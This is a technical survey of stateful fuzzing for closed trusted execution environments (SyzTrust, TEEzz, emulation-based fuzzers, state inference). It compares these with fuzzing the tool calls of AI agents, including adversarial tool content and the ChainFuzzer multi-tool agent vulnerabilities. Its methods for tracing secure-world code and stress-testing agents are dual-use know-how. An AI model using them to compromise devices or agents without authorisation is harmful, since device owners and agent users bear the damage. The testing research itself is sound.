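# Stateful fuzzing of closed trusted execution environments as a model for testing the tool use of AI agents

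## Fuzzing, trusted execution environments and tool-using agents

Fuzzing tests software by automatically generating large numbers of inputs, running the software on each one and watching for failures. Stateful fuzzing adapts this method to software whose response to a request depends on earlier requests. The fuzzer sends sequences of requests and tracks the state each sequence leaves the target in. State is whatever the target carries over from earlier steps that changes its response to the next one.

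A trusted operating system (trusted OS) is a small operating system that runs in an isolated part of a processor and protects keys and other secrets. Trusted OSes are harder to fuzz than most targets because vendors mostly keep the code private and many bugs appear only after a particular sequence of calls. AI agents are language models connected to software that lets them search files, send messages or change records. They also act through sequences of calls, and researchers have begun to fuzz them too.

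### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer starts from a seed, a saved input that the target accepts, such as a small valid image file for a program that opens images. It mutates the seed by making a small change, such as flipping a few bits or deleting a block, and runs the target on the result. During the run, it collects feedback, which is any signal about what the target did. It then applies an oracle, the rule for deciding whether the run exposed a failure. For ordinary software, the usual rule is that a crash counts as a failure. In the last step, retention, the fuzzer saves the input as a new seed for later mutations if the feedback shows that it made the target do something new, and discards it otherwise.

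Saving inputs that make progress lets small random changes add up. Suppose an input has to pass five checks in a row, each of which requires one particular byte value. A random guess at all five bytes succeeds about once in 1.1 trillion tries. A fuzzer that saves its progress after every check needs about 256 tries for each, or some 1,300 in all, if its mutations always change the right byte. In practice many mutations change the wrong byte, but the fuzzer still needs far fewer tries than random guessing.

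When the target is stateful, each seed is a sequence of inputs. *APFuzz* (2026), a fuzzer for network servers, starts with sequences of messages taken from real traffic. A fuzzer for an operating system starts with sequences of syscalls, the requests that applications make to the operating system.

How well retention works depends on what the fuzzer can observe. A black-box fuzzer observes only the target's outputs. It can still save an input that produces an unfamiliar reply, but it can't distinguish between two runs that differ internally and end in the same reply, so it may discard the more useful input. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program itself, for instance by treating inputs as unknowns and solving for the values that lead down each path. A grey-box fuzzer lies between the two. It gets some information from inside the run, usually through instrumentation, which is code added to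 the program to record what it does as it runs. *SDLLMFuzz* (2026) describes grey-box fuzzing as the dominant approach to finding vulnerabilities today.

The signal from inside the target is most often code coverage, which measures how much of the target's code the tests have run, commonly counted in branches. State coverage is the number of distinct states the tests have reached. To count states, a fuzzer needs state variables, which are stored values that help determine the state. It treats each new combination of their values as a new state. *APFuzz* collects both code coverage and state coverage.

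The two measures can give different results. *SyzTrust* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a fuzzer for trusted OSes on small connected devices, gives the example of two encryption methods, DES and AES. A sequence that sets up a DES operation may run the same code as one that sets up an AES operation, with only the arguments different. A fuzzer guided only by code coverage would then detect no new coverage in the second sequence and may discard it, losing the path to any later code that runs only for AES.

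### Inside a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that hardware isolates from the main operating system. Many TEEs use TrustZone, a set of security extensions that the chip designer Arm added to its application processors in 2004 and later adapted to microcontrollers (Pinto and Santos, *Demystifying Arm TrustZone*, 2019).

TrustZone divides a device into a normal world and a secure world. The normal world runs a large operating system, such as Linux, and its applications. The secure world runs far less code, typically a few services on a lightweight kernel, which gives an attacker fewer places to start. According to Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020), software in the normal world can access only normal-world memory, while software in the secure world can access the memory of both. On application processors, software called the Secure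 Monitor switches between worlds by saving one world's register contents and restoring the other's. Microcontrollers don't use a Secure Monitor; according to Wang and colleagues, their worlds are divided by memory region, and the processor switches between them automatically.

A typical request involves three pieces of software. A client application in the normal world requests a service, such as file encryption. A trusted application in the secure world provides that service, and the trusted OS beneath it supplies the ciphers, key storage and memory.

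GlobalPlatform, an industry standards body, publishes the interfaces between client programs, trusted applications and the trusted OS. According to OP-TEE's *GlobalPlatform API*, a page in the documentation of an open-source TEE, a client initialises a context, opens a session, invokes a command, closes the session and finalises the context, in that order. A client often invokes several commands in a row in one session. Each command carries a 32-bit number that identifies it and four parameters that can hold integers or point to shared memory. The trusted application then makes its own requests to the trusted OS through a second interface, defined in GlobalPlatform's *TEE Internal Core API Specification* (2021). These requests are the syscalls that a fuzzer of trusted OSes is meant to test, and a program in the normal world cannot make them directly.

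Much of the second interface works through handles. When a trusted application requests a new cryptographic operation, the trusted OS creates a record of it in its own memory and returns a handle, a token that identifies the record but contains no information about it. The application passes the handle back with every later call for that operation. If it passes a handle that the trusted OS never issued or has already closed, the trusted OS must raise a panic, an error that the application cannot catch. The panic kills that running instance of the application and closes its sessions and handles.

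### Why order matters: one cipher operation

Encrypting some data takes five calls, if the last chunk of data needs no special treatment. The table follows the 2021 specification.

| Call | What it does | State afterwards | When it panics |
|---|---|---|---|
| `TEE_AllocateOperation` | Creates the operation for a chosen algorithm and mode, and returns a handle | No key, not initialised | On errors that have no return code |
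| `TEE_SetOperationKey` | Copies a key into the operation | Key set, not initialised | If the handle is invalid |
| `TEE_CipherInit` | Starts the cipher, with a starting value where the algorithm needs one | Key set and initialised | If the operation has no key |
| `TEE_CipherUpdate` | Encrypts or decrypts a chunk of data; the application may repeat it | Key set and initialised | If initialisation has not happened, or the operation has already finished |
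| `TEE_FreeOperation` | Releases the operation and destroys its key material | Handle no longer valid | If the application frees the same handle again |

Given the same handle and the same data, the fourth call, `TEE_CipherUpdate`, processes the data if initialisation has happened and terminates the trusted application if it has not.

A fuzzer that keeps calling update on a fresh handle therefore tests little more than the check that rejects the call, whatever arguments it passes. To reach the encryption code, it must first make three other calls, and in practice more, because the application has to allocate a separate object for the key and fill it before it can set the key. GlobalPlatform requires the panic here, reasoning that careless handling of returned errors often creates vulnerabilities, so the panic is not a bug. A tester is looking for cases where the trusted OS fails to detect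 the mistake, or where a correctly ordered sequence of calls crashes the trusted OS itself.

Some of the rules are easy to miss. Carriere (2017) notes in a comment in OP-TEE's AES example code that an operation cannot be reset until it has a key. On mTower, Samsung's trusted OS for microcontrollers, Wang and colleagues traced a sequence that loads a dummy key before the real one. The rules also change between versions. A later release of GlobalPlatform's *TEE Internal Core API Specification* adds variants of some functions that return an error code where the originals panic, so the same wrong order can either terminate the application or produce an ordinary error, depending on which function the application calls.

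### Agents and their tools

An agent is a language model together with the program that lets it call tools in a loop. The model itself only produces text. The agent program, which is ordinary software, sends the model a context containing the instructions, the conversation so far and a description of each available tool. Each description includes a schema that gives the tool's name and the arguments it takes. The model answers with either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. For a tool call, the agent program runs the function, adds the result to the context and sends the context back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting another tool or the agent program reaches a limit.

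Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) describe its three parts in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*. The host is the AI application, a server wraps an outside service and offers it as tools, and a client inside the host maintains the connection to one server. Servers can also offer resources, such as files for the model to read, and prompts, which are reusable templates. The client first queries the server for what it offers, and each tool call after that is a request followed by a response.

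The order of calls matters here too. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a restaurant booking from Friday to Saturday, and the agent has one tool that finds bookings and another that changes them. The model calls the first tool with the user's name and gets back the booking's identifier. It then calls the second tool with that identifier and the new date. If it called the second tool first, it would have no identifier to send, or would have to make one up.

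The booking identifier works like the cipher handle. One call returns it, the next takes it as an argument, and it refers to a record that the caller cannot see. MCP's designers have made this pattern more explicit. Up to 2025, client and server opened with a handshake and could keep a session going between calls. The July 2026 version dropped both, so the protocol is now stateless. According to the release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server that still needs to keep state across calls should issue an explicit handle and have the model pass it back as an argument. MCP's developers found that this works better than session state hidden in the transport layer. The change helps a tester a little, because anyone who can read the tool calls can now read the handle too, though not the data the server stores under it.

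Testers have less control over the calls when they test an agent, which weakens the parallel. A fuzzer of a trusted OS generates every call and sets the order. With an agent, the tester controls the user's request, and perhaps the contents of a file or web page that a tool returns, but the model chooses the tools. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, contrast the model's choice of tools with an ordinary software library, where explicit calls in the code determine which functions run and when. Of the 1,723 applications they studied, only 37.2% had a step that blocked a tool from running until a person approved it. In most of the others, any tool that is switched on runs as soon as the model calls it.

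Mistakes also have different effects. A trusted application that misuses a handle usually crashes immediately, whereas a booking service is more likely to return an error message when an agent calls it out of order. The message goes into the context like any other result, and the model may then do the search it skipped and continue, though the record of the run still shows the wrong order.

### What might carry over

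Some parts of a stateful fuzzer are easier to adapt to agents than others. Seeds and mutation seem easy at first, since a tester can save a user's request, change it slightly and run the agent again. The sequence of tool calls can serve as feedback. *VeriGrey* (2026) already uses it this way, wrapping each tool in a thin layer of logging that records the tool's name and arguments. The oracle is harder because an agent can make a mistake, such as moving a booking to the wrong day, without causing a crash. Repeating a run is also harder, since the same request can lead the model to make different calls on different runs.

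Some evidence suggests that sequences matter for agents as they do for trusted OSes. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 popular agents, and 82.74% of them needed more than one tool, although the fuzzer was built to look for multi-tool flaws.

Work on fuzzing trusted OSes grew out of kernel and firmware testing, while agent fuzzers borrow from grey-box fuzzing in general. No paper seems to have compared a stateful TEE fuzzer with an agent fuzzer part by part, so the comparison has to draw on separate literatures with different targets, different criteria for what counts as a bug and no shared benchmark.

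### Closed-source and unobservable

A target is closed-source if the tester has no source code for it, and unobservable if the tester sees only its outputs and gets no signal from inside the run. These conditions are separate, although people often assume that a closed-source system is also unobservable.

In the SyzTrust study, Wang and colleagues had the source code of mTower, but not of TinyTEE, from Tsinglink Cloud, or Link TEE Air, from Ali Cloud. They could fuzz all three with feedback from inside, which required both development boards whose processors can record the instructions they execute and the ability to install their own trusted application. They expect to need the provider's help with a trusted OS that stays within a tight supply chain, such as ISEE-M. *APFuzz*, by contrast, adds its instrumentation to the source code, so it cannot fuzz a closed-source server.

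The same split applies to agents. A tester who builds an agent program around a commercial model has no access to the model's weights but sees every tool call and result, which is enough for a kind of grey-box testing. A tester facing a finished product on a company's servers may see only the final reply, even if the agent program's source code is published. Of the applications that Majeed and colleagues studied, 90.8% log at least part of what happens when a tool runs, but the agent's operator decides whether an outside tester can read that log.

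## How a closed trusted OS is run and traced from outside

Wang and colleagues' fuzzer, SyzTrust, splits its work between two machines. A PC generates the tests, stores the seeds and calculates coverage. A development board with a microcontroller runs the trusted OS and as little else as possible, because the chip is too small to also run a fuzzer. A debug probe, which engineers normally use to load and inspect software on a chip, connects the two. It reads and writes the chip's memory directly and records the instructions the processor executes.

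The software on the PC is a modified version of Syzkaller, Google's fuzzer for operating system kernels. Wang and colleagues kept its method of generating tests but replaced the part that executes them.

### Templates and seeds

A trusted OS would reject almost any request made of random bytes. Syzkaller avoids this with templates that list each syscall and the types of its arguments. A template can also mark a value as a resource, meaning that one call returns it and a later call takes it as an argument.

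Wang and colleagues wrote 37 templates by hand, covering all the standard cryptographic functions in GlobalPlatform's specification. Syzkaller's template language accepts an address as a resource but not a complex data structure, so they added eight helper calls that each take such a structure and return its address.

Templates produce well-formed calls, but not necessarily in a useful order or with arguments that fit together. For example, an encryption operation needs a key that suits the chosen mode. Seeds supply working call orders and matching arguments. Nobody had published a collection of seeds for trusted OSes, so the team made one from OP-TEE's test suite. They automatically inserted code into the suite's trusted applications to log every syscall with its arguments, then converted the logs into seeds. They also marked each value that one call returned and a later call used, because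 otherwise a seed would replay an old handle that is meaningless in a new run.

Seeds from OP-TEE suit mTower and TinyTEE because all three follow the same published interface. Link TEE Air has its own interface, so the team had to extend the templates for it. They say this takes little work for anyone who has the vendor's documentation.

### Delivering a test to the secure world

SyzTrust makes the syscalls through a trusted application of its own, paired with a client application in the normal world. Each test takes four steps:

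1. The PC encodes the sequence of calls as compactly as it can, replacing the name of each syscall with a number.
2. The debug probe writes the encoded test to a fixed location in the chip's memory.
3. The client application, which monitors that location, passes the data to the trusted application.
4. The trusted application decodes the data and makes the syscalls one at a time.

The fixed locations differ between boards. In their setup instructions for mTower, Wang and colleagues tell the tester to run a small utility that prints the addresses and to check them against a configuration file before fuzzing starts.

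### Recording instructions without instrumentation

Many of Arm's processors contain an Embedded Trace Macrocell (ETM), a circuit that monitors the instruction and data buses and reports what the processor executes. It sends a packet only at certain points, such as branches, and a reader who has the program can fill in the instructions between them. The program needs no added code and runs at close to its normal speed.

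The board that Wang and colleagues used has no buffer to store these packets, so the debug probe streams them to the PC while the test is running. The stream contains too much at first, because the ETM records everything the chip runs, including the client application, the normal world's operating system and the trusted application. SyzTrust uses two filters to isolate the trusted OS:

- **The event filter** switches tracing on and off around each syscall. The trusted application changes one variable in memory just before the call and another just after it. A watchpoint unit in the processor detects these writes and starts or stops the trace.
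- **The address filter** restricts the trace to the secure world's range of memory addresses, which excludes any normal-world code that happens to run during the call.

Because tracing restarts for every syscall, SyzTrust can also tell which call in a sequence reached new code.

SyzTrust then computes branch coverage from the raw packets, because matching them with the program's disassembled instructions to reconstruct the exact path takes a lot of computing. It hashes the address in a branch packet together with the record of which conditional instructions after it the processor executed and which it skipped. Each new hash is an ID that counts as new branch coverage. If two runs start from the same address but differ at the second condition, they produce different IDs.

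This calculation doesn't require a copy of the trusted OS's code, which vendors often encrypt. The result is only a count, which is enough to tell whether a test reached something new and should be kept as a seed, but not what share of the trusted OS remains untested.

### Resets, faults and speed

The probe resets the chip before every test. Otherwise, state left over from one test could affect the next, and SyzTrust might attribute coverage or a crash to the second test when the first one caused it.

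The resets also let the team remove a stage of Syzkaller. In that stage, Syzkaller repeats a promising test to confirm that its coverage is real, then tries to shorten it by removing one call at a time. Resetting the chip for every test makes the repeats unnecessary, and shortening was not worth the time. In a 48-hour trial on mTower, Syzkaller shortened only 56 sequences, 18 of them by a single call.

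SyzTrust's oracle is the HardFault, an exception that an Arm microcontroller raises after a serious error, such as an access to invalid memory. SyzTrust detects it by reading the processor's fault registers. The researchers then reproduce the crash, list the functions that were active at the time, and treat crashes with the same top three functions as one bug before looking for the cause by hand.

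This oracle misses any error that doesn't make the processor fault. A trusted OS could overwrite neighbouring memory, or accept a call it should reject, and keep running. Wang and colleagues built a tool that checks for memory errors, TEEKASAN, to help analyse crashes. It relies on instrumentation that a compiler adds, so they could use it only on open-source trusted OSes.

On average, SyzTrust takes 6,290 milliseconds to run a test and collect its feedback, or about 13,700 tests a day. Most of this time is spent executing the test, which contains 14.4 syscalls on average. Tracing adds little because the trace of a single syscall is usually smaller than 2 kilobytes, which the probe can transfer in about 12 milliseconds at its peak speed. Coordination and analysis take roughly 1% of the total time.

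### The access SyzTrust assumes

Wang and colleagues argue that SyzTrust's two requirements, an installable trusted application and a chip with tracing enabled, are normal for this class of device. Manufacturers that buy a trusted OS usually need to add their own trusted applications, so vendors allow it. The team also found that microcontrollers from all five chip makers they checked leave secure-world debugging on by default, though each has a way to lock it. They estimate that SyzTrust can run directly on three of the six major trusted OSes for small devices, and on the other three after some changes.

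A development board meets these conditions, but the manufacturer of a finished product has good reason to prevent both. A crash that SyzTrust finds may also be harder for an attacker to trigger, because SyzTrust's trusted application can make any syscall with any arguments, whereas an attacker in the normal world has to go through the trusted applications already on the device. A client can still trigger one mTower bug, CVE-2022-38511, by passing an oversized key length. For other bugs, the attacker might first have to get a malicious trusted application onto the device, for instance by disturbing the chip with electromagnetic pulses.

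### TEEzz: fuzzing a phone from the normal world

Retail phones run only signed code in the secure world, so a tester can't install a trusted application like SyzTrust's. *TEEzz* (Busch, Machiry and colleagues, 2023) presents a black-box fuzzer for such phones that tests the trusted applications rather than the trusted OS beneath them. The tester first roots the phone, which gives full control of Android but not of the secure world.

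TEEzz uses recordings of real requests to generate valid ones. When an Android service needs a trusted application, it calls a vendor library, which packs the request into bytes and passes them to a driver. TEEzz records the request at both points. The library's interface shows the type of each value, and the bytes passed to the driver show where the value is placed. TEEzz then looks for values that appear in one reply and again in a later request, such as a reference to a key. To check a suspected link, TEEzz replays the sequence without that link and discards it if the later request still succeeds. In one set of recordings, Busch and colleagues identified 565 requests that depended on earlier replies, and TEEzz handled 457 of them correctly.

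During fuzzing, TEEzz sends mutated sequences straight to the driver, which bypasses the library's checks. Its only feedback is the replies and whether the phone reboots. It sends between 0.7 and 12.7 requests a second and, by default, restarts the phone after every 500 inputs to clear accumulated state. Some targets recover badly, so the team had to factory-reset a Nexus 5X 130 times, and they built a phone case with a motor that presses the power button.

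TEEzz tested 18 trusted applications on four phones and found 40 bugs. It could test the nine applications that vendors had encrypted because it never reads the code. One of the encrypted applications crashed, compared with five of the unencrypted ones, but the sample is too small to show whether encryption makes bugs harder to find.

Busch and colleagues also compared TEEzz with coverage-guided fuzzers on OP-TEE, which they could instrument. On a key-management application, TEEzz reached up to 52% of the code without coverage feedback. The best of three versions of AFL++, a widely used grey-box fuzzer, reached 25%. It had coverage feedback, TEEzz's seeds and the ability to send several requests in a row, but it did not track the links between replies and later requests. TEEzz found all 13 bugs that turned up in the experiment. The AFL++ versions together found ten, missing three that needed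 accumulated state.

Coverage feedback mattered more on simple targets. On two demonstration applications, AFL++ reached 69% and 74% of the code without seeds. The researchers had to build the competing fuzzers themselves because the closest existing system wasn't public, which weakens the comparison.

### PARTEMU: emulating the whole trusted OS

*PARTEMU* (Harrison, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2020), by a team mostly from Samsung, ran trusted OSes off their devices in an emulator, a program that imitates a processor and the hardware around it. An emulator can trace every instruction, so the tester gets full coverage feedback without a special chip.

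A phone contains too many undocumented parts to imitate them all, so the team looked for the ones a trusted OS depends on. For example, the real bootloader, which starts the system, needs storage hardware that open-source emulators don't support well enough. But the trusted OS only needs a bootloader to prepare its startup data and start it, so a short program can replace the real one. For four trusted OSes, the team had to imitate 235 hardware registers, most of which followed a few simple patterns, and three devices with more complicated behavior. They also had to supply 52 data values and 17 software functions.

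PARTEMU fuzzed 194 trusted applications from 12 phone makers and one maker of connected devices, and found new vulnerabilities in 48 of them. It could also test a trusted OS itself. In Qualcomm's QSEE, it found crashes in code that a real device wouldn't normally run.

Researchers disagree about whether an outsider could do the same. Harrison and colleagues report that the trusted OS's binary shows how most hardware should respond. Busch and colleagues point to non-disclosure agreements and missing data sheets, and add that the approach fails if the vendor encrypts the software. Nobody has settled the question by trying. *TÄMU* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Samsung's team hasn't released PARTEMU and that nobody has reproduced it.

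### Running trusted applications without their OS

Moving a single trusted application is much easier than moving a whole trusted OS. *LightEMU* (Shan, Nissankararao and colleagues, 2023) extracted trusted applications from phone makers' firmware and ran them as ordinary programs in the normal world of an Arm development board. It replaced each instruction that would call the trusted OS with a jump to its own substitute code.

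Moving the applications to the normal world solves the tracing problem. Shan and colleagues considered tracing them inside the secure world of retail devices, but judged that few manufacturers would leave the trace interface open. In the normal world of their own board, they could switch it on themselves. LightEMU handled about 100 requests a second, roughly ten times as many as TEEzz, and found three distinct crashes in eight applications. To check that the move didn't change how applications behave, the team ran one in both worlds on the same inputs and got similar patterns of branches. However, they had written that application themselves, so the result is weaker evidence for commercial ones.

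LightEMU can't find bugs in the trusted OS because it leaves the trusted OS out. Shan and colleagues defend this choice with a survey of 180 published TrustZone vulnerabilities, 146 of which were in trusted applications. The survey may partly reflect where people have looked for bugs. Wang and colleagues list several fuzzers for trusted applications but knew of only one earlier fuzzer for trusted OSes, which worked only on open-source ones.

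More recent work mostly continues in this direction. TÄMU, which Mao and colleagues published in January 2026, also runs trusted applications without their OS, but it intercepts their calls to GlobalPlatform's standard functions. A substitute written for one of these functions works for every vendor that follows the standard. But 94% of the applications they examined also use vendor-specific functions. Substitutes for the standard functions alone, including those of the C library, make 39% of the code reachable. Adding substitutes for the ten most useful vendor-specific functions raises that to 90%.

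TÄMU ran 67 applications from four vendors' TEEs, and the project found 17 new vulnerabilities, 12 by fuzzing and five during development. The team reproduced 11 of them on real phones. They couldn't reproduce five others because they had no phone with the right application, and the last was a small memory overflow that didn't crash the phone. Of 154 crashes under emulation, 42 were false alarms that occurred only because TÄMU had no substitute for a function.

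TÄMU is newer than SyzTrust and TEEzz, but its fuzzing is less stateful. Each test sends a single command, and the team fuzzed only the 30 applications that take their input in one simple block. Mao and colleagues describe constructing state automatically as an open research problem.

Two other recent projects are narrower. *Qualcomm Trusted Application Emulation for Fuzzing Testing* (Fan, Chang and Shie, 2025) also intercepts an application's function calls. According to Mao and colleagues, it emulated one application and reproduced a known bug in it. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (Ichikawa, 2025) ran Linux and OP-TEE together in an emulator and measured the coverage of both, using memory addresses to tell them apart. This method requires no change to the source code or binaries, although OP-TEE is open source. It found a previously unknown vulnerability that appeared as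 a fault in the Linux kernel, so a fuzzer monitoring only the trusted OS could have missed it.

### What "closed-source" hid

The table compares the access that the five main fuzzers need.

| Fuzzer | What it runs | Access the tester needs | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyzTrust | A trusted OS on a development board | Permission to install a trusted application; tracing enabled | Instruction trace and memory contents |
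| TEEzz | Trusted applications on a retail phone | A rooted phone; client libraries to record | Replies and reboots |
| PARTEMU | A trusted OS and its applications in an emulator | Unencrypted binaries; enough knowledge of the hardware to imitate it | Full code coverage |
| LightEMU | A trusted application on an Arm board | An unencrypted application; a board with tracing | Instruction trace |
| TÄMU | A trusted application in an emulator | An unencrypted application; substitutes for vendor-specific functions | Full code coverage |

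None of these fuzzers needs source code, but three protections limit them. Encryption rules out emulation, code signing stops testers from installing their own trusted application, and disabled tracing removes coverage feedback on the device. A vendor can apply any of these protections without the others.

Wang and colleagues could get most of what a fuzzer needs from TinyTEE and Link TEE Air, even though both are closed source. They had documentation of the calls, a record of the branches each call took, direct access to memory and a clear signal when the processor faulted. They could read the bytes behind a handle, but they didn't know which bytes held the state of an operation and which held a pointer or a key, so SyzTrust has to infer this from how the bytes change. They also couldn't compile in checks for silent memory errors.

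On phones where the vendor had applied all three protections, Busch and colleagues could not see the code at all. A log on Huawei's phones still listed the active functions after a crash, but on Qualcomm's phones they had to sort the crashes by hand.

Physical measurements may eventually recover some of the missing feedback. A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary with the instructions it executes, and two fuzzers for embedded devices use these variations as a rough substitute for coverage. *Fuzz'EMup* (2026) measures the emissions. *PowerFuzz* (2026) measures power use and covered more code than *Fuzz'EMup* on an Arm microcontroller, without access to the firmware's binary, its source code or the hardware's specification. That chip ran at only 7.37 MHz, and its maker had not designed it to keep secrets from someone taking such measurements.

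## How SyzTrust infers hidden state and uses it to choose tests

Before SyzTrust can use state as feedback, it has to work out which of the bytes behind a handle are state variables.

### Finding the state variables

Wang and colleagues began with GlobalPlatform's specification and several open-source TEEs, in which they identified two important structures. An operation structure describes a cryptographic operation in progress, and an object structure holds the key or other data that the operation uses. Both contain fields, such as `operationState` and `flags`, that determine what the trusted OS does with the next call. A closed trusted OS that follows the same standard should have equivalent fields, but in its own layout.

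SyzTrust finds these fields by monitoring how the bytes change. It first fuzzes the target for 24 hours from the initial seeds and records the contents of both structures. It splits the contents into four-byte fields and counts how many different values each field takes. A field that holds part of a key, a pointer or encrypted data has a new value almost every time, so SyzTrust discards any field that takes more than 80 values.

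SyzTrust then runs mutated seeds containing the calls that allocate, initialise, update and finish an operation, and varies the arguments that select the algorithm and mode. It keeps the fields that change with these calls and arguments.

Suppose a structure has four fields: a buffer address, a number identifying the algorithm, a flag that changes from 0 to 1 when the application initialises the operation, and a version number that never changes. The first step removes the address and the second removes the version number, which leaves the algorithm and the flag. If there are two algorithms, these fields have four possible combinations of values, and SyzTrust counts each as a separate state.

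During fuzzing, SyzTrust records the address of each new structure, reads the chosen fields after every syscall, and hashes their combined values to check for a new state. A DES sequence and an AES sequence differ in the algorithm field, so SyzTrust saves both even if they execute the same code.

The researchers checked how each trusted OS uses the inferred variables, counting a variable as correct if it appeared in a condition that controls what the program does next. They read the source code of mTower and OP-TEE, and five people with reverse-engineering experience examined the binaries of TinyTEE and Link TEE Air. Across the four systems, 70 of the 84 inferred variables were correct, a precision of 83.3%. Precision was between 82.6% and 87.5% on the three systems that follow GlobalPlatform's standard, and 71.4% on Link TEE Air.

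Some of the 14 variables wrongly identified as state variables were fields that record the length of a buffer. Others were buffers whose contents rarely changed, so the first step didn't remove them. According to Wang and colleagues, these errors created a few false states and had little effect on fuzzing. They don't report how many real state variables the method missed. Those misses could matter more, because if SyzTrust misses a variable, it treats two different states as one and may discard the only seed that leads to the second.

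The inference also needs a person to identify the right structures. Link TEE Air doesn't use GlobalPlatform's two structures, so the team found a substitute in the vendor's header file, a pointer named `context` that the application passes to successive AES calls.

### Reading state from replies, memory or source code

Many earlier stateful fuzzers test network servers, whose replies often contain information about their state. *AFLNET* (Pham, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2020) presented the first fuzzer guided by both code coverage and state coverage. It treats the status code in each reply as the server's current state.

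In FTP, a protocol for transferring files, code 331 means the server has accepted a username and needs a password. To test that state, AFLNet sends the recorded username unchanged, then a mutated password message, then the rest of the recorded sequence. If the mutation produces a wrong password, the server replies with code 530, "not logged in". This code hasn't appeared before, so AFLNet saves the sequence as a seed.

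This simple signal can be enough to find serious bugs. *AFLNet Five Years Later* (Meng, Pham and colleagues, 2024) describes how AFLNet found a shortcut between the initial and playing states of Live555, a video-streaming server, that the protocol doesn't allow. AFLNet saved the sequence, kept mutating it and reached a critical vulnerability, CVE-2019-7314.

Status codes can also be misleading. Natella (2021) points out in *StateAFL* that a web server may return the same code, 200, for a request that only reads a page and for one that changes stored data. FTP's codes describe the last request rather than the whole session, and the encryption protocol TLS has no such codes. Replies from trusted OSes also lack codes that identify the internal state.

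Natella's fuzzer, StateAFL, therefore takes the state from the server's memory. During compilation, StateAFL adds code that tracks each block of memory the server allocates and copies its contents after every request-reply exchange. At the end of the session, StateAFL retains only the blocks that lasted from the first exchange to the last, because any data the server needs to keep between requests must be in one of them. It also sets new memory to zero so that leftover data isn't mistaken for state.

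Even this long-lived memory contains some noise, such as connection numbers that differ from run to run. StateAFL therefore uses a locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar hashes to similar contents. If a new hash is close enough to an earlier one, StateAFL assigns it to the same state.

Before fuzzing starts, StateAFL runs each seed four times to decide how close two hashes must be to count as the same state. The same messages should lead to the same states, so any distance between the hashes from these runs must be noise. StateAFL sets its threshold at the 90th percentile of these distances. If five inputs in a row then produce new states, the threshold is probably too low, and StateAFL raises it.

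SyzTrust removes noisy fields before fuzzing and compares the rest exactly, whereas StateAFL keeps all long-lived memory and ignores small differences. StateAFL's approach needs no knowledge of which structures matter, but it could merge two states that differ only in one small flag. In Natella's tests on 13 network servers, StateAFL matched or beat earlier fuzzers on code coverage and bugs, without any adjustment for each protocol.

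Fuzzers with access to the source code can look for state variables directly. *StateFuzz* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2022) found them in Linux and Android drivers with static analysis, which examines a program without running it. It then instrumented the drivers to report the variables' values. StateFuzz reached 19% more code and 32% more states than Syzkaller, and found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

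*Stateful Greybox Fuzzing* (2022) uses a simpler clue, which is that programmers often store a protocol's state in a variable with named values, such as INIT and READY. The 50 most widely used open-source protocol implementations all do this. A fuzzer that tracked these variables found stateful bugs twice as fast as the fuzzer it extended.

StateAFL and StateFuzz both add code to the target, which a tester can't do with a closed trusted OS. SyzTrust needs only access to the target's memory and information about which calls and arguments change the state.

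### Choosing the next test

SyzTrust keeps a bucket of seeds for each state and counts how often tests have hit that state. When a test reaches a new state, SyzTrust creates a bucket for it and adds the test. When a syscall in a test runs new code, SyzTrust adds the test to the bucket for the state the trusted OS is in after that syscall, even if that state isn't new. The same test can be in several buckets.

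To choose a seed for mutation, SyzTrust first chooses a state. If tests have hit state *i* a total of *h*ᵢ times, the probability of choosing it is:

P(*i*) = (1/*h*ᵢ) ÷ (1/*h*₁ + 1/*h*₂ + … + 1/*h*ₙ)

Suppose tests have hit three states 100, 10 and 1 times. Their weights are 0.01, 0.1 and 1, which add up to 1.11. SyzTrust therefore chooses the first state about 0.9% of the time, the second 9% and the third 90%.

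This preference fades as tests hit the rare state more often. Once they have hit the third state ten times, it has the same weight as the second. If the other counts haven't changed, SyzTrust then chooses each of those two states about 48% of the time.

After choosing a state, with a preference for unfamiliar ones, SyzTrust chooses a seed from that state's bucket with a probability proportional to the number of branches the seed covers. For example, it chooses a seed that covers 300 branches three times as often as one that covers 100.

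Under this rule, a poor definition of state can lead SyzTrust to neglect real states. If the filter misses a field that holds part of a key, every test with a new key appears to reach a new state. Each of these false states has a single hit, so it gets the highest weight. With 1,000 of them, SyzTrust would choose a real state with ten hits only about once in 10,000 tries.

It isn't clear how much the rule itself contributes to SyzTrust's results. Wang and colleagues tested it only in combination with saving seeds that reach new states. AFLNet's default rule also favours rarely tested states, along with states that have led to new coverage before. Meng and colleagues cite a comparison in which AFLNet's rule, random choice and taking the states in turn all led to similar code coverage.

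### What state feedback added on mTower

The team compared SyzTrust with Syzkaller and with two reduced versions of SyzTrust. One had no state feedback, and the other treated the entire contents of the two structures as state, including keys and pointers. Each fuzzer ran on mTower for 48 hours, and the team repeated the experiment ten times.

| Fuzzer | What counts as state | Average branches | Average bugs per run | Different bugs across ten runs |
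|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syzkaller | No state feedback | 1,191 | 16 | 26 |
| SyzTrust without state feedback | No state feedback | 1,983 | 20 | 28 |
| SyzTrust with whole structures | Every byte of both structures | Below 1,983 | 20 | 31 |
| Full SyzTrust | The inferred variables | Below 1,983 | 21 | 35 |

The paper's abstract reports that SyzTrust achieved 66% higher code coverage than Syzkaller, 651% higher state coverage and 31% better bug-finding, but these figures don't all describe the same version of SyzTrust. The full version reached 2,132 states on average, compared with 284 for Syzkaller, and found 21 bugs, compared with 16. The version without state feedback achieved the 66% gain in code coverage by using the extended templates and dropping the stage in which Syzkaller repeats and shortens tests.

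State feedback slowed the growth of code coverage. The full version of SyzTrust spends part of its time mutating seeds that reach new states but no new code. In a longer experiment, the full version took 74 hours to reach 1,984 branches, one more than the version without state feedback had reached in 48 hours.

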